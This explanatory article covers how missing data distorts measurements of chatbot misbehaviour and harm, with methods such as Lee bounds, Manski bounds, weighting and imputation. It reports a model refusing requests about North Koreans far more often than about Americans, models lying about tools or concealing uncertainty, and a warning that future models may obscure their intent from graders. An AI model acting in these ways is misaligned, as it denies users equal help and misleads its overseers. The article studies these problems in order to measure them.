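Some researchers discard refusals because there seems to be nothing in them to score. Brueckner and colleagues started with 200 requests and dropped 22 that at least one model had refused, so that all nine models would have the same tasks. This makes sense for comparing scientific skill, but they acknowledge that the benchmark therefore can't show how models handle requests near a developer's safety boundary.

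Discarding refusals can also hide unequal treatment. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about American and North Korean people with different mental health histories. They used one set of prompts to ask how the model would feel about situations such as renting the person a room, and another to ask what to do in situations such as a request for housing assistance. Each set produced 360 replies.

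A filter that looked for phrases like "I can't" removed 154 genuine refusals, all from Llama 3.1. In the first set, Llama had refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it had refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. Scoring only the remaining replies would not reveal this disparity.

Putting the refusals back didn't solve the problem. Kashif and colleagues ran seven bias detectors on them, including word lists and AI judges. The judges that could distinguish between replies usually rated a polite refusal as unbiased, so the group that Llama refused more often looked better treated. Without refusals, one judge flagged replies about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans, and including refusals lowered that ratio to 2.03. A word list called HurtLex appeared to detect the disparity only because it contains the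 word "can", which its software found in every "I can't".

The filter itself was fragile. Twenty refusals used a curly apostrophe that the original search pattern didn't recognize. If the team hadn't noticed, the ratio of refusals in the second set would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

The study can't show how common the problem is, because only one of the three models refused anything. That model may also have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea, not to nationality as such. But the remedy that Kashif and colleagues propose is easy to apply, since it only requires reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias score for the replies that were not refusals.

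A refusal is a known outcome, so it should stay in the denominator if a company wants a misbehavior rate per request. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 dangerous requests, refuses 600 and gives harmful answers to 40 of the other 400. After an update, it refuses 800 and gives harmful answers to 30 of the other 200. The rate of harmful answers per request has fallen from 4% to 3%, but a team that discards refusals would calculate a rise from 10% to 15%.

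### Grading without the model's reasoning

A grader can also miss misbehavior because it sees only part of what the model wrote. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and outside researchers generally can't read it. They might see a confident answer when the reasoning shows that the model was guessing. As with redacted text, the conversation is then scored incorrectly rather than left unscored.

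Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran their deployment simulation on 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the estimated misbehavior rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. For kinds of misalignment such as lying about tools, they graded the replies with and without the model's reasoning. Their estimates for these kinds were off by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it.

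Sheahan and Carroll give larger errors in their blog post on the same work, 3.6 with the reasoning and 4.0 without. They analyzed five models there instead of the paper's three, adding o3 and GPT-5, and say this is why some of their numbers differ from the paper's.

The difference in the paper was not statistically significant (p = 0.115, in a test that used a likelihood score instead of these factors). But the blog post lists only eight kinds of misalignment, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect, and its result does not show that graders can do without the reasoning. The effect also varied widely among the eight kinds. For concealed uncertainty, the error became roughly three times as large without the reasoning, which is unsurprising because the reasoning may be the only place where the model's doubts appear.

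These factors don't measure how many cases the grader missed, since they count overestimates and underestimates alike. A developer could find out by grading the same conversations both ways and publishing how many flags disappear for each kind of misbehavior. The result would still depend on the reasoning being honest. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may skip important steps or learn to obscure their intent, in which case the most deceptive models could be the hardest to grade.

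### A log that failed without an alert

A company can lose records for months without noticing. In November 2025, OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones and did not correctly configure one of them to publish audit logs. Customers of OpenAI's API use these logs to see who created a key, added a user or changed a project. Safety grading uses different logs, but the same kind of fault could affect those too.

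According to OpenAI's incident report, the fault affected 18 types of event. A second, unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and there was no alert for a drop in the number of logs. OpenAI learned of the problem from customers and opened an incident on February 19, 2026, about three months after the change. Engineers fixed it in just over two hours but could recover only part of the missing data. The details of who had made each change were permanently lost.

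A simple volume check would have caught this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers normally create about 2,000 keys a day and never fewer than 1,800. An alert set at 1,500 would have gone off on the first day with none in the log. The check has to cover each type of event separately, because if the missing types made up 2% of all events, the total would fall by only 2%, which could easily be mistaken for a quiet day. OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops by event type.

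For safety logs, a company could count stored transcripts, cut-off runs and unreadable verdicts by product and model version. A setup error like OpenAI's would erase all of the affected service's records, whether harmful or harmless, leaving none to reweight, as with the toxic conversations missing from WildChat's public release.

Volume checks won't catch small losses caused by the misbehavior itself. If one agent run in 10,000 shuts down its own logging, the daily total barely changes. To catch those runs, the company could have a separate system give every run an ID when it starts, then list the IDs that have no transcript.

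## Users who quit

A crashed server or an unreadable verdict can remove a single conversation from a company's data, but when a person stops using a chatbot, the company loses all their future conversations and can no longer see how they are doing. Some harms, such as dependence on the chatbot or a slow decline in mood, only show up in the same person over weeks or months, so measuring them requires counting people instead of conversations. Some of those people will quit, switch to a competitor or die, and the company will ban others, so its later averages describe only the people who stayed.

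In this invented example, five people use a companion chatbot and rate their wellbeing from 0 to 10 each month.

| User | Month 1 | Month 2 | Still a user in month 2? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| B | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| C | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| D | 4 | 3 | No |
| E | 2 | 1 | No |

Average wellbeing among current users rose from 5.4 to 6.7, although nobody improved and three people got worse. The average for all five people fell to 4.8, but the company can't see that because D and E no longer answer its survey.

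Comparing the remaining users with their own earlier scores removes the false improvement, since the average for A, B and C fell from 7.0 to 6.7. It still understates the decline, because the users who left each got worse by a full point, while those who stayed got worse by a third of a point on average.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If a chatbot harms people by making them dependent on it, those people may be the last to leave. Contented casual users would leave sooner, and average wellbeing among current users could fall even if no one's wellbeing had declined.

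### Who leaves and who stays

A survey can follow people after they leave an app. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI and invited them to answer again about a year later. Of the 439 who did, 108 had stopped using the chatbot. The researchers could still ask these 108 people how they were, although Character.AI's logs would contain nothing about them after they left.

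People who used the chatbot more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, with the odds nearly doubling for an increase of one standard deviation in intensity. Sustained use was also associated with lower wellbeing. We can't tell from the study whether the chatbot caused the lower wellbeing, but the association is a reason to doubt that the people who stay are the ones doing best.

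The study also lost participants, and 743 people never answered the second survey. Most had left Prolific, the website where they were recruited, and the researchers could no longer contact them. Of the roughly 478 people still on the site, 92% answered. The people who answered were not a random sample. The odds of answering were about 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher initial wellbeing, and about 37% lower for each standard deviation of heavier use.

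To adjust for this, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction. It first uses people's answers to the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning. It then adds a term based on that chance to the main model, to stand in for unmeasured reasons for returning that may also affect the outcome. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no direct effect on the outcome. The number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific strongly predicted whether they returned, and it probably has little to do with chatbots. The correction still depends on assumptions about the unmeasured reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't remove all the bias.

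Many studies check whether the people who left resembled the others at the start. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a study that recontacted 149 people a year after a five-week experiment, and 114 answered. The 35 who didn't had started with similar levels of AI dependence, within 0.22 standard deviations of those who did. But with so few people, that result is compatible with a true difference of half a standard deviation. The study measured problematic use, its main outcome, only at the follow-up, so it could not compare the two groups on it. All 149 had also completed the original five weeks, so the check excludes anyone the chatbot drove away during the experiment.

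People describe quitting chatbots for different reasons, which a departure alone doesn't reveal. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year, then left after an update made it colder. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), 17 posts (5.4%) came from people who had left Character.AI because its replies felt too censored and boring. Other teenagers had tried to quit because they felt addicted, but came back days or weeks later. In the logs, all of these people would look alike, as accounts that stopped sending messages. Quitting might even be the healthiest thing a dependent user could do, so a company can't treat every departure as a sign of harm.

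### How experiments have handled dropout

Random assignment can show whether a particular chatbot drives people away. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run soon after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Half of the participants were assigned to a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about the shooting. A quarter debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions, and the rest read a list of facts about the event.

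Of 766 people, 32 dropped out of the debunking conversation, three out of the conversation about pets and none out of the reading group. Both conversations had a minimum of five rounds, so the effort of chatting probably doesn't explain the difference between them. Some people may have disliked having a chatbot argue with them. If the chatbot was also least likely to change those people's minds, an analysis of finishers alone would make it look more persuasive than it was.

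Costello and colleagues kept the dropouts in their main analysis and assumed that their beliefs hadn't changed. Under this assumption, the debunking chatbot reduced people's belief in their own conspiracy theory by 7.0 points more on a 100-point scale than the conversation about pets did. The assumption is cautious, but it would be more cautious to assume that the dropouts became more convinced, since an irritating argument can have that effect. About 10% of the conspiracy believers in the debunking group dropped out. If each of them had become a hypothetical 20 points more convinced, the effect would shrink by about two points.

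A second experiment, run after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, had 1,982 participants. Of these, 28 dropped out of the debunking group, 12 out of the group that talked about pets, and three out of the reading group.

Users can also quit for more mundane reasons, such as a technical fault. In one experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), another study of debunking, 5.1% dropped out of the standard debunking conversation, compared with 2.4% of the control group and 0.8% of people who received a single message. Eight of the 26 dropouts had received no reply from the AI because the first call to the model failed. Excluding everyone whose first call failed, dropout was still higher in the standard conversation, so the fault explains only part of the difference. The researchers could check this only because they had logged the failures.

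*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Across four experiments, 3.5% to 5.0% of people who had been matched with a partner left before giving a final answer. Dropout differed between groups in two of the experiments, where more people left the human conversations than the AI or control ones. The main analysis excluded everyone who dropped out. If people who found a human persuader unconvincing were the most likely to leave, excluding them would make the human persuaders look better than they were and understate AI's advantage.

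Excluding people after random assignment can have the same effect as dropout. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that randomly assigned people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT. The trial enrolled 2,539 people, and the final analysis included 981. The rules excluded people who missed the daily task three days in a row, wrote too few messages or didn't keep to their assigned version. A dull or upsetting chatbot could cause any of these, so the final groups may contain different kinds of people even though random assignment made the original groups similar.

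Equal dropout rates would not show that dropout was random either. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) lost 29% of its participants and found no significant difference in dropout between groups (p = 0.064), which it took as a sign that the losses were largely random. Technical problems do seem to explain many of them. But a friendly chatbot might drive away people who find it creepy, while a formal one drives away people who are lonely. If each lost 29%, the rates would match, but the people remaining in the two groups would still differ.

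### Lee bounds

Economists can put bounds on how much unequal dropout distorts a comparison. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) examined whether Job Corps, a US training program, raised wages. The government had randomly chosen who could enroll, so the two groups were alike at the start. But only people with jobs have wages, and the program also affected who had a job, so the employed people in one group might have differed from those in the other.

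Suppose a company randomly assigns people to chatbot A or chatbot B and asks about their wellbeing a month later. It gets answers from 90% of group A and 80% of group B. Everyone belongs to one of four types, depending on what they would do with each chatbot:

| Type of person | Answers if given A? | Answers if given B? | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Always answers | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Answers only with A | Yes | No | 10% |
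| Answers only with B | No | Yes | 0%, by assumption |
| Never answers | No | No | 10% |

The zero in the third row is the monotonicity assumption: switching someone from B to A may keep them in the study but can never drive them out. Everyone who answers in group B must then belong to the "always answers" type. Because the assignment was random, the same type makes up 80% of group A. The other 10% who answered in group A would have been lost with B. They make up 10 of every 90 answers, or 11.1%, and in general the extra share is:

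share to trim = 1 − (lower retention rate ÷ higher retention rate)

Nobody knows which answers in group A are the extra ones, so Lee's method calculates bounds from the two extreme cases. Removing the highest 11.1% of scores gives the lowest average that the "always answers" type could have with A, and removing the lowest 11.1% gives the highest possible average. Subtracting group B's average from each gives the two bounds.

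In an invented example, each group has 100 people. In group A, 90 people answer, of whom 10 score 2, 70 score 6 and 10 score 9, for an average of 5.9. In group B, 80 people answer and average 5.0, so A appears better by 0.9. Without its ten highest scores, A's average is 5.5. Without its ten lowest instead, it is 6.4. The true effect is therefore between 0.5 and 1.4, apart from sampling error.

That range applies only to people who would answer with either chatbot. It doesn't measure B's effect on the people it drove away, who may be the ones it harmed most. Death creates the same gap in medical trials. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) gives the example of a drug's effect on quality of life, which doctors can observe only in patients who survive.

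The method also works badly for rare harms. Suppose 10,000 people get each chatbot, with the same retention rates, so 9,000 answer in group A and 8,000 in group B. Serious harm is reported by 90 people in group A (1%) and 40 in group B (0.5%). The 1,000 people trimmed from group A could include all 90 who reported harm, or none. The harm rate among people in group A who would answer whichever chatbot they got could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 1.125%, so we can't tell from the data which chatbot is worse.

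### What the bounds did to the results

Costello and colleagues calculated Lee bounds for the conspiracy believers in both experiments. In the first, 89.8% finished the debunking conversation and 97.7% finished the one about pets, so they trimmed 8.1% of the pet group. The debunking conversation reduced people's belief in their own theory by between 7.5 and 12.0 points more than the pet conversation did, or between 2.8 and 16.6 after allowing for sampling error. Compared with the list of facts, the reduction was between 1.8 and 9.0 points, but the range included zero after allowing for sampling error. The first experiment therefore gives good evidence that the debunking chatbot worked better than small talk about pets, but not that it worked better than a list of facts.

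The second experiment lost fewer people, so the largest trim was 2.4%. All seven of its significant immediate effects remained clearly different from zero, including the finding that the chatbot reduced people's belief in their own theory more than the list of facts did.

The longer-term results were less robust. A month after the second experiment, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories (p = 0.044). When the researchers gave more weight to participants who resembled those who hadn't returned, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.16). Reweighting barely changed the follow-up results of the first experiment, but it couldn't correct for the 27 believers who had quit the original session. None of them came back, so the follow-up included no one like them who could be given more weight.

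In the persuasion experiments, AI's advantage over humans stayed above zero under Lee bounds, so unequal dropout can't explain it if monotonicity holds. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants, and 2,782 (about 69%) of those from the three experiments on political attitudes answered. By then, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's remaining 1.5-point advantage also held under reweighting and bounding.

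Bounds are this favorable only when few people drop out or the effect is large. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, had to trim 29.3% of its control group for one task. The estimated effect was a gain of 0.8 points, but the bounds ran from a loss of 1.6 to a gain of 1.9.

### When monotonicity is doubtful

Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that it is sometimes unclear whether monotonicity holds, and proposes a weaker version of the assumption. The debunking experiments give a reason to doubt monotonicity. Among believers in the first experiment, more people finished the conversation about pets than the debunking one. In the second, slightly more finished the debunking one (97.2% against 96.5%). The bounds for the first experiment therefore require that debunking never made anyone stay who would have quit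 the pet conversation, and the bounds for the second require that it never made anyone quit who would have finished the pet conversation. Both assumptions could hold, since the events and the AI models differed between experiments, but it seems more likely that both conversations put off a few people for different reasons.

This assumption is most dangerous when the retention rates are nearly equal, because there is almost nothing to trim and the bounds look precise. At week 90 of the Job Corps study, the estimated effect on wages was between 4.2% and 4.3%, although about 54% of wages were missing. If the program had helped some people into work and kept as many others out of it, the true range would have been much wider. By the end of the four-year follow-up, Lee could rule out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. Without the assumption, the worst-case bounds ran from −75% to 80%.

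*Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains how trimming separately among people with the same background characteristics, such as age or earlier use, can narrow the range.

### What a randomized rollout could supply

Ordinary production logs don't support Lee bounds, because nobody assigned users to models at random. People choose which model to use and whether to pay for a better one. If a company replaces a model for everyone on the same day, the new model's first users are the people who hadn't already quit because of the old one. Their average wellbeing could be higher than that of the old model's users even if the two models were equally harmful.

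A staged release could solve this if the company chose at random which accounts got the new model first, rather than starting with paying customers or one country. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the basic design is practical. The month-long trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. 1,820 of them finished, and dropout did not differ significantly between versions. Ordinary users would probably leave in larger numbers, since they haven't signed up for a study.

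The company would have to assign whole accounts to each model, instead of single conversations, and keep counting every account after its owner left. It could then compare how many people quit under each model, and no data would be missing because it could see whether each account returned. It could use Lee bounds to estimate the effect on wellbeing, but these would leave out people who would stay with one model and quit if given the other. To learn about those people, it would have to contact them after they quit, as the Character.AI survey did.

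Kirk and colleagues also found that the warmer versions lost much of their initial appeal over the month, yet people who used them grew more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. These users gained no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health. A company that treated high retention as a sign that a rollout was safe might therefore choose the version that fostered more dependence.

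### Bans

A ban is dropout caused by the provider, and it is informative because the provider chooses whom to ban based on what they did. The banned account has no further activity, but its owner may continue elsewhere. If they open a new account that the provider fails to link to the old one, the logs show one user who stopped at the ban and a new user with no past violations.

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who, according to Canadian police, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company's misuse scans had detected the account but that OpenAI had not referred the suspect to the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy disclosed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the person had also used a second account (O'Leary,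 2026). OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found the second account only after the person's name became public.

One case can't show how often banned users return, and O'Leary gives no figure. But even a modest number of returns could make bans look more effective than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 1,000 people who each got harmful help from its model once a month. If 300 of them carry on as before under new accounts that the company can't link to the old ones, harm from the banned accounts falls to zero, but the true reduction is 70%. The company would also wrongly attribute 300 harmful conversations a month to new users.

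Other users may move to a competitor, whose logs the first company can't see. OpenAI has promised to get better at detecting people who return, which would also improve its estimates. But better detection would first identify the people who make the least effort to hide, and those who hide more carefully may also be the most dangerous.

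## Bounds and corrections when some conversations are missing

A company that knows how many conversations it has lost, but nothing about their content, can calculate the lowest and highest misbehavior rates consistent with its data. To get a narrower range or a single figure, it has to assume something about the missing conversations.

### Worst-case bounds

The company can't observe the misbehavior rate among missing conversations, but that rate must lie between 0 and 1. Putting each extreme into the weighted average for the true rate gives the bounds:

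(1 − m) × observed rate ≤ true rate ≤ (1 − m) × observed rate + m

The lower bound assumes that every missing conversation was harmless, and the upper bound assumes that every one was harmful. The gap between them is m, no matter how many conversations the company grades.

The statistician William Cochran tried bounds like these on surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the formal theory to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski, and the bounds are now usually named after him.

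In the invented service with 1,000,000 conversations, the company held 100 harmful ones and was missing 100,080. The lower bound is 100 in a million, or 10 per 100,000. The upper bound is 100,180 in a million, or about 10,000 per 100,000. That range includes the true rate of 20, but also almost any other plausible rate. If the company still held 100 harmful conversations, it could be missing at most 200 of the million for the upper bound to fall to 30 per 100,000.

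The bounds are much more useful for common outcomes. If a grader found an unsupported claim in 40% of stored conversations and 10% of all conversations were missing, the share among all conversations would be between 36% and 46%. The company could say that more than a third of its conversations contain such a claim, whatever was in the missing ones.

An election poll illustrates how wide bounds can be when most of the data are missing. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) reanalyzed a New York Times/Siena poll from the summer of 2024, to which about 1.4% of the people called had responded. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about everyone else, Dominitz and Manski put Trump's support at 50.1%, plus or minus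 49.3 points.

Their 50.1% is the midpoint of the worst-case bounds, which they recommend because it minimizes the largest possible error. The midpoint would be a very poor estimate for a rare harm. In the million-conversation example, it is about 5,000 per 100,000, or 250 times the true rate. Publishing both bounds instead of a single estimate would be better.

Knowing the topic of every missing conversation doesn't narrow the bounds, because every missing conversation could still be harmful. Topic labels help only if the company also assumes something about how missing conversations compare with stored ones on the same topic.

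### Inverse-probability weighting

The most common corrections assume that data are missing at random, so that missing conversations resemble stored ones of the same type. Inverse-probability weighting then weights each stored conversation to represent itself and the missing ones like it. In an example from Carpenter and Kenward's *Introduction to Inverse Probability Weighting* (2005), only one person in a group of three responds, so that person's response has to count three times.

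For a misbehavior rate, the method has four steps:

1. Choose features that the company knows for every conversation, including the missing ones, such as topic and type of account.
2. Estimate the chance that a conversation with those features survived. With a few groups, this is the share that survived in each. With many features, the company can fit a logistic regression.
3. Give each graded conversation a weight of 1 divided by that chance.
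4. Divide the total weight of the flagged conversations by the total weight of all the graded ones.

Suppose a service has 100,000 emotional-support chats, 30% of which are missing, and 900,000 other chats, 5% of which are missing. The company grades every chat it still has and finds harm in 100 of every 100,000 stored emotional-support chats and in 5 of every 100,000 other stored chats.

| | Emotional support | Other | All |
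|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All chats | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stored chats | 70,000 | 855,000 | 925,000 |
| Harmful stored chats | 70 | about 43 | about 113 |
| Weight of each stored chat | 1.43 | 1.05 | |
| Harmful chats after weighting | 100 | 45 | 145 |

The pooled observed rate is about 12.2 per 100,000. Reweighting raises it to 14.5 by restoring the riskier chats to their original share.

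The reweighted rate would still be wrong if harmed users deleted more chats within each group. Suppose users had deleted half of the harmful chats in each group. There would originally have been 140 harmful emotional-support chats and about 86 harmful chats in the other group, for a true rate of 22.6 per 100,000. The company's files would look the same, so it would still calculate 14.5. The usual 95% interval around that estimate, about 11.8 to 17.2, would exclude the true rate.

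The company could get the right answer by giving every flagged chat a weight of 2, but only if it already knew that half of the harmful chats had survived. The National Research Council describes such weights, which depend on the outcome, and notes that one cannot check them using the data.

### Multiple imputation

Another approach is to fill in the missing verdicts. The simplest version fills in each one once and treats it as real, but this overstates the company's certainty. Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, warn that replacing missing values with the observed average can produce intervals that are too narrow, biased estimates, or both. Multiple imputation fills in the gaps several times and uses the differences between the results to measure the uncertainty added by the missing verdicts.

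First, the company uses the graded chats to build a model that predicts the chance of harm from a chat's known features. It draws a plausible version of that model, to allow for the fact that its estimates are uncertain. For each missing chat, it then makes a random draw with the predicted chance of harm and records the result as "harmful" or "harmless". This gives one completed dataset, from which it calculates a rate. It repeats the process with a new version of the model each time and averages the rates. If there are M completed datasets, the variance of the final estimate is:

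total variance = average variance within datasets + (1 + 1/M) × variance between datasets

In the two-group example, each completed dataset would have about 30 harmful chats among the 30,000 missing emotional-support chats and about two among the 45,000 other missing chats. Adding the 113 harmful chats in storage gives 145 again. Both methods reach 14.5 because they rest on the same assumption.

Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, objects that imputation only restates an assumption in a more complicated form. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches the true rate only if the average of the filled-in values matches the true average of the missing ones. A researcher willing to assume that average could use it directly and get the same answer with less random error. This is a good argument when estimating a single misbehavior rate. If a company is missing 30,000 emotional-support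 chats and believes that 100 of every 100,000 were harmful, it can add 30 to its count without simulating the missing values.

Imputation is more useful when different conversations are missing different pieces of information. Seaman, White and colleagues explain in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* (2012) that weighting needs only a model of which records are complete, while imputation needs a model of the missing values themselves. Imputation usually gives more precise estimates, but a poor model can cause serious bias if it has to fill in many values.

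They therefore examine combining weighting with imputation, and apply the combination to a study of people born in Britain in 1958. By age 45, 41% of the group had missed the follow-up visit. Weights can account for these people, while imputation fills in scattered gaps for those who attended. A chatbot company could similarly use weights for deleted chats and imputation for stored chats whose verdicts its software couldn't read. The full text of the stored chats would help predict the missing verdicts.

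### Signs that a correction has failed

Both methods need enough stored conversations of every type. Suppose the service also had 10,000 chats in a language that its storage system handled badly, and only ten of them were stored. Each stored chat would get a weight of 1,000. If one of the ten was harmful, the estimated rate for the whole service would rise from about 14 to 113 per 100,000.

The effective sample size is a useful warning sign. It equals the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, and is roughly the number of equally weighted conversations that would be as informative. Before the company adds the new language, its 925,000 stored chats have an effective sample size of about 917,000. Adding those ten chats cuts it to about 92,000.

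The error bars may not show this problem. If none of the ten chats was harmful, which is by far the most likely result, the usual interval would barely change, even though the company had learned almost nothing about 10,000 conversations. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) says that standard methods "tend to fail silently" when the effective sample size is small.

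Analysts often cap extreme weights or drop the records that carry them. With a cap of 10, the ten chats would represent 100 conversations instead of 10,000. The estimate would be steadier, but it would largely ignore that language. *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (2022) notes that these steps can change the population an estimate describes. It would be more honest to leave the language out of the main rate, state how many chats it accounts for, and give separate bounds for them.

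Rare harms are hard to impute even in larger groups. If the true rate in a group is 5 per 100,000, there is about a 61% chance that 10,000 stored chats will include no harmful ones. An imputation model may then estimate the group's rate of harm as zero, or become too unstable to use. This problem is called perfect prediction. The plan for *CRISTAL*, a trial of drugs to prevent blood clots after hip and knee replacements, specifies 100 imputed datasets but rules out its standard imputation method if perfect prediction could cause any bias.

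*Recovery of information from multiple imputation* found that imputation can introduce more bias than leaving out incomplete records when a lot of data is missing and the imputation model fits badly. It recommends comparing the results of both analyses. A large difference is a reason to look closer, though it may only mean that the correction is working, as with the 12.2 and 14.5 in the two-group example.

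The features used for weighting can be missing too. In *Attention‐deficit hyperactivity disorder symptoms and brain morphology*, researchers wanted to weight children partly by their mothers' mental health, but about 30% of that information was missing. Weights built without first filling in the gaps gave biased results. The same could happen if a company's topic classifier failed on the most distressed or confusing conversations.

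If the company deletes the topic labels along with the chats, it can no longer calculate the weights. Goel and colleagues distinguish datasets that lack only the outcome from those that lack whole rows. They show that when whole rows are missing because of their features, analysts can't recover the original mix of those features from the surviving rows, however many there are. The rates within each group may still be correct.

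In the two-group example, suppose the company knows that 75,000 chats are missing but not which group they came from. The corrected rate would be 18.8 per 100,000 if they were all emotional-support chats and 11.7 if none were. This uncertainty remains even if missing and stored chats in the same group are equally likely to be harmful, but a running count of chats by topic would remove it.

Better records can also make the main assumption more believable. The National Research Council recommends measuring things that predict both the missing values and whether they are missing. For a chatbot, these might include giving an answer a thumbs-down or deleting the chat very soon after an answer. If users who react this way are more likely to have received a harmful answer, comparing their deleted chats with stored chats from users who reacted similarly would remove some of the bias. The company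 would have to keep these signals after deleting the text, and users' privacy choices may not allow that.

### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

A company can also assume less than either correction requires and accept a range instead of a single estimate. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) bounds a rate for which nearly all the outcomes were missing. By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population. Without any assumption about the untested, the bounds on the share of people infected were more than 99 percentage points wide.

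Because testing was mostly for people with symptoms or a known contact, Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. This assumption, which for conversations means capping the relative rate, k, at 1, narrowed the range for Illinois to between 0.1% and 51.7%. Much of the remaining width came from possible test errors, since Manski and Molinari allowed for up to 40% of negative results being wrong. With perfect tests, the upper bound would have been about 20%. A grader that misses harm would similarly affect any range based on a cap for k, because the cap multiplies a rate that is too low.

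A cap of 1 would be hard to defend for deleted chats, since the harm may be why people delete them. The table shows the effect of higher caps in the million-conversation example, where the true rate is 20 per 100,000 and k is about 9.

| Assumption about k | Range for the true rate per 100,000 |
|---|---:|
| At most 5 | 10.0 to 15.6 |
| At most 10 | 10.0 to 21.1 |
| At most 20 | 10.0 to 32.2 |
| No cap | 10 to about 10,000 |

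Even a generous cap makes the range much more useful, but if the cap is too low, the range will be narrow and exclude the true rate, as in the first row.

Some researchers cap the difference between the two groups instead of the ratio. Dominitz and Manski show that if non-respondents were between 0 and 10 percentage points less likely than respondents to favor Trump, the poll's estimate of Trump's support would be 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. A 10-point cap is too loose for a rare harm because it allows a difference of 10,000 cases per 100,000 conversations, so a cap on the ratio makes more sense.

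A credible cap is hard to establish. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) shows that when researchers choose a sample at random, they can calculate how likely the sampled and unsampled groups are to differ by more than a given amount. They can't do this for deleted chats, because users didn't choose at random which ones to delete.

A single cap on k can also mislead when groups lose different shares of their chats. In the two-group example, when users deleted half of the harmful chats in both groups, k was about 2.3 for emotional-support chats and 19 for the others. The values differed because a far smaller share of the other group's harmless chats was missing. A cap of 10 would be higher than needed for emotional-support chats and too low for the others.

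It may be easier to set limits on the share of harmful chats that survive. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on a 2013 method by Aronow and Lee, which assumes that every unit's unknown chance of entering the sample lies between two fixed values. In the two-group example, the company found 113 harmful chats. If it believed that between 50% and 95% of its harmful chats had survived, it would conclude that there were originally between 119 and 226, or 11.9 to 22.6 per 100,000 chats. It can calculate this rate because it counted all the chats, so only the number of harmful ones is uncertain.

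The company can also make different assumptions depending on why a record is missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for HIV rates in Malawi. It treats test results as randomly missing if staff were careless or the person had moved away, and makes no assumption about the rest. That narrows the bounds, although people who move may have a different risk of HIV from people who stay.

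In the invented flow account, the observed rate is 25 per 100,000. Capping k at 10 for all missing conversations gives a range of 14.7 to 118 per 100,000. If the company applies the cap only to deleted chats and assumes that the other missing conversations resemble the graded ones, the range is 23.5 to 38.5. Whether this narrower range is reasonable depends on the second assumption, which covers far more conversations than the cap does.

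### Using AI readings when ratings are missing

Sometimes the transcript is available but the outcome is missing, as when a customer talks to a support chatbot and leaves without rating it. Chen and colleagues propose having an AI model read every transcript, rated or not, and using its readings to narrow the bounds on the average rating. They call such a reading a "weak shadow variable".

The method assumes that among customers who would give the same rating and are alike in other recorded ways, the AI's reading is unrelated to whether they leave a rating. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because the ratings that customers didn't leave are unknown. The method doesn't require the AI to predict ratings accurately.

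Take an invented case with only two ratings, good and bad. The AI flags 80% of the conversations that customers rated bad and 10% of those they rated good. Among conversations without a rating, it flags 24%. If q is the share of those customers who had a bad experience, then:

0.24 = 0.80 × q + 0.10 × (1 − q)

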